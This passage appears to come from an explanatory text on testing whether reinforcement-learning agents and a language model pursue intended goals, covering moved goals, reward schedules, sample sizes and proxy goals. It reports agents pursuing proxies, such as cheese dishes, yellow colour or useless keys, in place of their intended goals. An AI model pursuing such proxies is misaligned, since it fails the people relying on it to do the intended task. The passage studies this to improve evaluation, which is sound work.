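Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow the expert scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, so the measure is 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the order scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that works out the order by itself scores 20 in every condition, which gives 0. The measure is also 0 for an agent that never scores, so readers need the raw scores as well. In one training run, the measure rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experimenting.

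In the main tests, the expert left after 900 steps. Agents trained with an expert who came and went continued to score well for several more periods of 900 steps, while agents trained with the expert always present could not continue alone. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes hiding the expert as a way to both test and train an agent's memory. The test requires a task that the agent can't solve by exploring alone, because otherwise the agent could succeed without remembering anything.

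An agent can remember an expert's behaviour without pursuing the task's goal. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept following it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right.

They also could not tell whether the agent remembered a path through space or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves but keeping their order the same, though they did not run this test. This would be the fourth condition in the table, with the guide gone and the goals moved. An agent that remembered only the path would walk through the places where the spheres used to be.

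### Choosing the new positions

Moving the goal can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned. One way to avoid this is to change the layout without changing its difficulty. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of the whole grid, with its position and the goal marked, and chose one move at a time.

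The researchers reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (exchanging its rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the length of the shortest path and the density of walls. The researchers compared 300 pairs of grids for each change and found no statistically significant effect on success or on the share of optimal moves. For the swap, the p-value for success was 0.39. This is evidence against a strong preference for particular directions or places, although it does not prove that the success rates were equal. The experiment also did not remove any reward, and the model had little chance to memorise a route because the grids kept changing.

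An agent may also fail because it represents the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some errors therefore probably came from an incorrect representation of the grid rather than from pursuit of another goal. However, only about 70% of the reconstructed cells were correct, so some of these moves may have fit the reconstruction by chance.

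Another approach is to train the agent on several goal positions and reserve one for the test. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a Minecraft maze with three possible goals, each marked by two cake blocks. They trained agents on two of the goals and then tested them on all three. A curtain in the centre hid the goals at first, so the agents had to explore.

The study compared reward schedules. The sparse reward was 1 for coming within two blocks of the goal. With the dense reward, the agent also earned 0.001 for each step closer once it was within five blocks of the goal, and lost it again if it moved away. Some agents switched between the two rewards after 1, 2 or 3 million of their 10 million training steps. The idea for starting with sparse rewards came partly from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had first explored a maze without reward did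 better than other rats once rewards began. The table shows performance scores for two of the goals, with ranges covering the three switching times.

| Training reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, then dense | 69.7–77.2 | 57.6–63.6 |
| Dense throughout | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| Sparse throughout | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Dense, then sparse | 52.0–57.3 | 54.5–57.3 |

Agents that lost the dense reward partway through training did worst. But the agents were still learning after the switch, as in Luo and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, so the result does not apply to a finished policy. The scores also do not separate agents that had trained on a goal from those that had not. Even then, an agent could reach a new goal by searching every corridor until the episode ended. Park and colleagues also measured episode length, which helps distinguish a long search from a direct approach. Agents that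 began with sparse rewards and switched to dense ones had the shortest episodes.

Testing only one new goal position can give a misleading result, particularly if that position lies on the agent's usual route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mouse agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions, and mapped the average return for each position. Some agents succeeded in only part of the maze, which an overall average would have hidden.

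An evaluator should try both short and long moves, because the distance also matters. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese appeared at random within a region in one corner of the maze during training. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### How many episodes and training runs

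The patterns in the invented table are so different that a modest number of episodes can distinguish them. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 independent episodes in each condition with the mixed agent. With the goal moved, it succeeds in 90 episodes when the reward is shown and 10 when it is withheld. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.042.

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 80 ± 8.3 percentage points, so the true effect is probably between 72 and 88 points. With only 25 episodes per condition, the interval would be about 63 to 97 points, which is still well above zero.

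Small effects take far more episodes to detect. The mixed agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92% when the evaluator withholds the reward and leaves the goal in place. With 100 episodes per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. An evaluator would need over 1,000 episodes per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point drop. Using the same starting states and random seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of episodes needed.

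The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent samples of the situations that matter. A hundred nearly identical episodes on one layout would give a precise success rate for that layout but little information about others.

Running more episodes also can't show what would happen if the designer trained the agent again. Suppose five training runs produce agents with success rates of 92%, 91%, 10%, 93% and 90% in the fourth condition. Four look like goal-seekers, and the other has probably learned something else. The evaluator should report each run separately, because the average of about 75% describes none of them.

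One run is enough to show that a training method can produce the wrong goal, but showing that it rarely does takes many runs. If ten out of ten runs produce agents that seek the goal, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure. Each CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 59 runs would take about 1,770 hours.

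### Proxies that move with the goal

Even an agent that gets a perfect result in all four conditions may be pursuing a proxy, something other than the goal that led to the same behaviour in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an example in which the cheese always sits on a dish. If the evaluator moves the cheese and the dish together, a mouse that seeks the dish gets the same scores as one that seeks the cheese. The evaluator has to separate the two objects to tell which one the mouse is seeking. In this maze, separating them in as few as 1% of training levels was enough for standard training to teach the mouse to go to the cheese.

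The proxy can also be a feature of the goal itself, such as its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a diagonal line. But a test that only moved the yellow line could not have shown that colour mattered more to the agent than shape.

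Earlier training can affect which features an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent received +1 for reaching its goal and −0.1 for every other step. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 trained on a single goal and 96 on two goals in sequence. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

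The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs that had a clear favourite. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Existing preferences could also weaken new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, presumably because it could already find the new goal by its colour.

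Brown and Young also built simple models to predict these preferences. A model that used the whole training history predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for one using only the last stage. A model that did not use the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so the order had only a small effect overall. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence of goals, although the many similar sequences partly make up for this.

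These results suggest that an agent given a shaping reward for reaching a landmark may keep seeking the landmark after the designer rewards only the final goal. The study did not test this directly, because its agents learned complete goals and never lost a shaping reward. An evaluator could test it by moving the landmark away from the route to the goal.

An agent can learn to pursue a useful intermediate step as a proxy for its task even when that step earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

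A language model may pursue a useless key without having been trained on the task. GPT-OSS-20B picked one up in 17% of runs on a grid with no door to unlock, although it reached the goal in 98.9% of them. On another grid, where one of two equally short paths to the goal contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference within the margin of error of about 12 points for about 100 pairs of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Most of this behaviour appeared in the model's route and would not have been detected from its success rate alone.

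The four conditions also leave the value of the goal unchanged, so they can't show whether an agent that finds the coin wherever it is would still go to it if it became harmful. Only a form of outcome devaluation could test that. The usual measurement problems also remain. An unfamiliar constant can disrupt a goal-seeker, leaked progress information can keep a reward-follower on course, and a faulty success check can distort all four scores.
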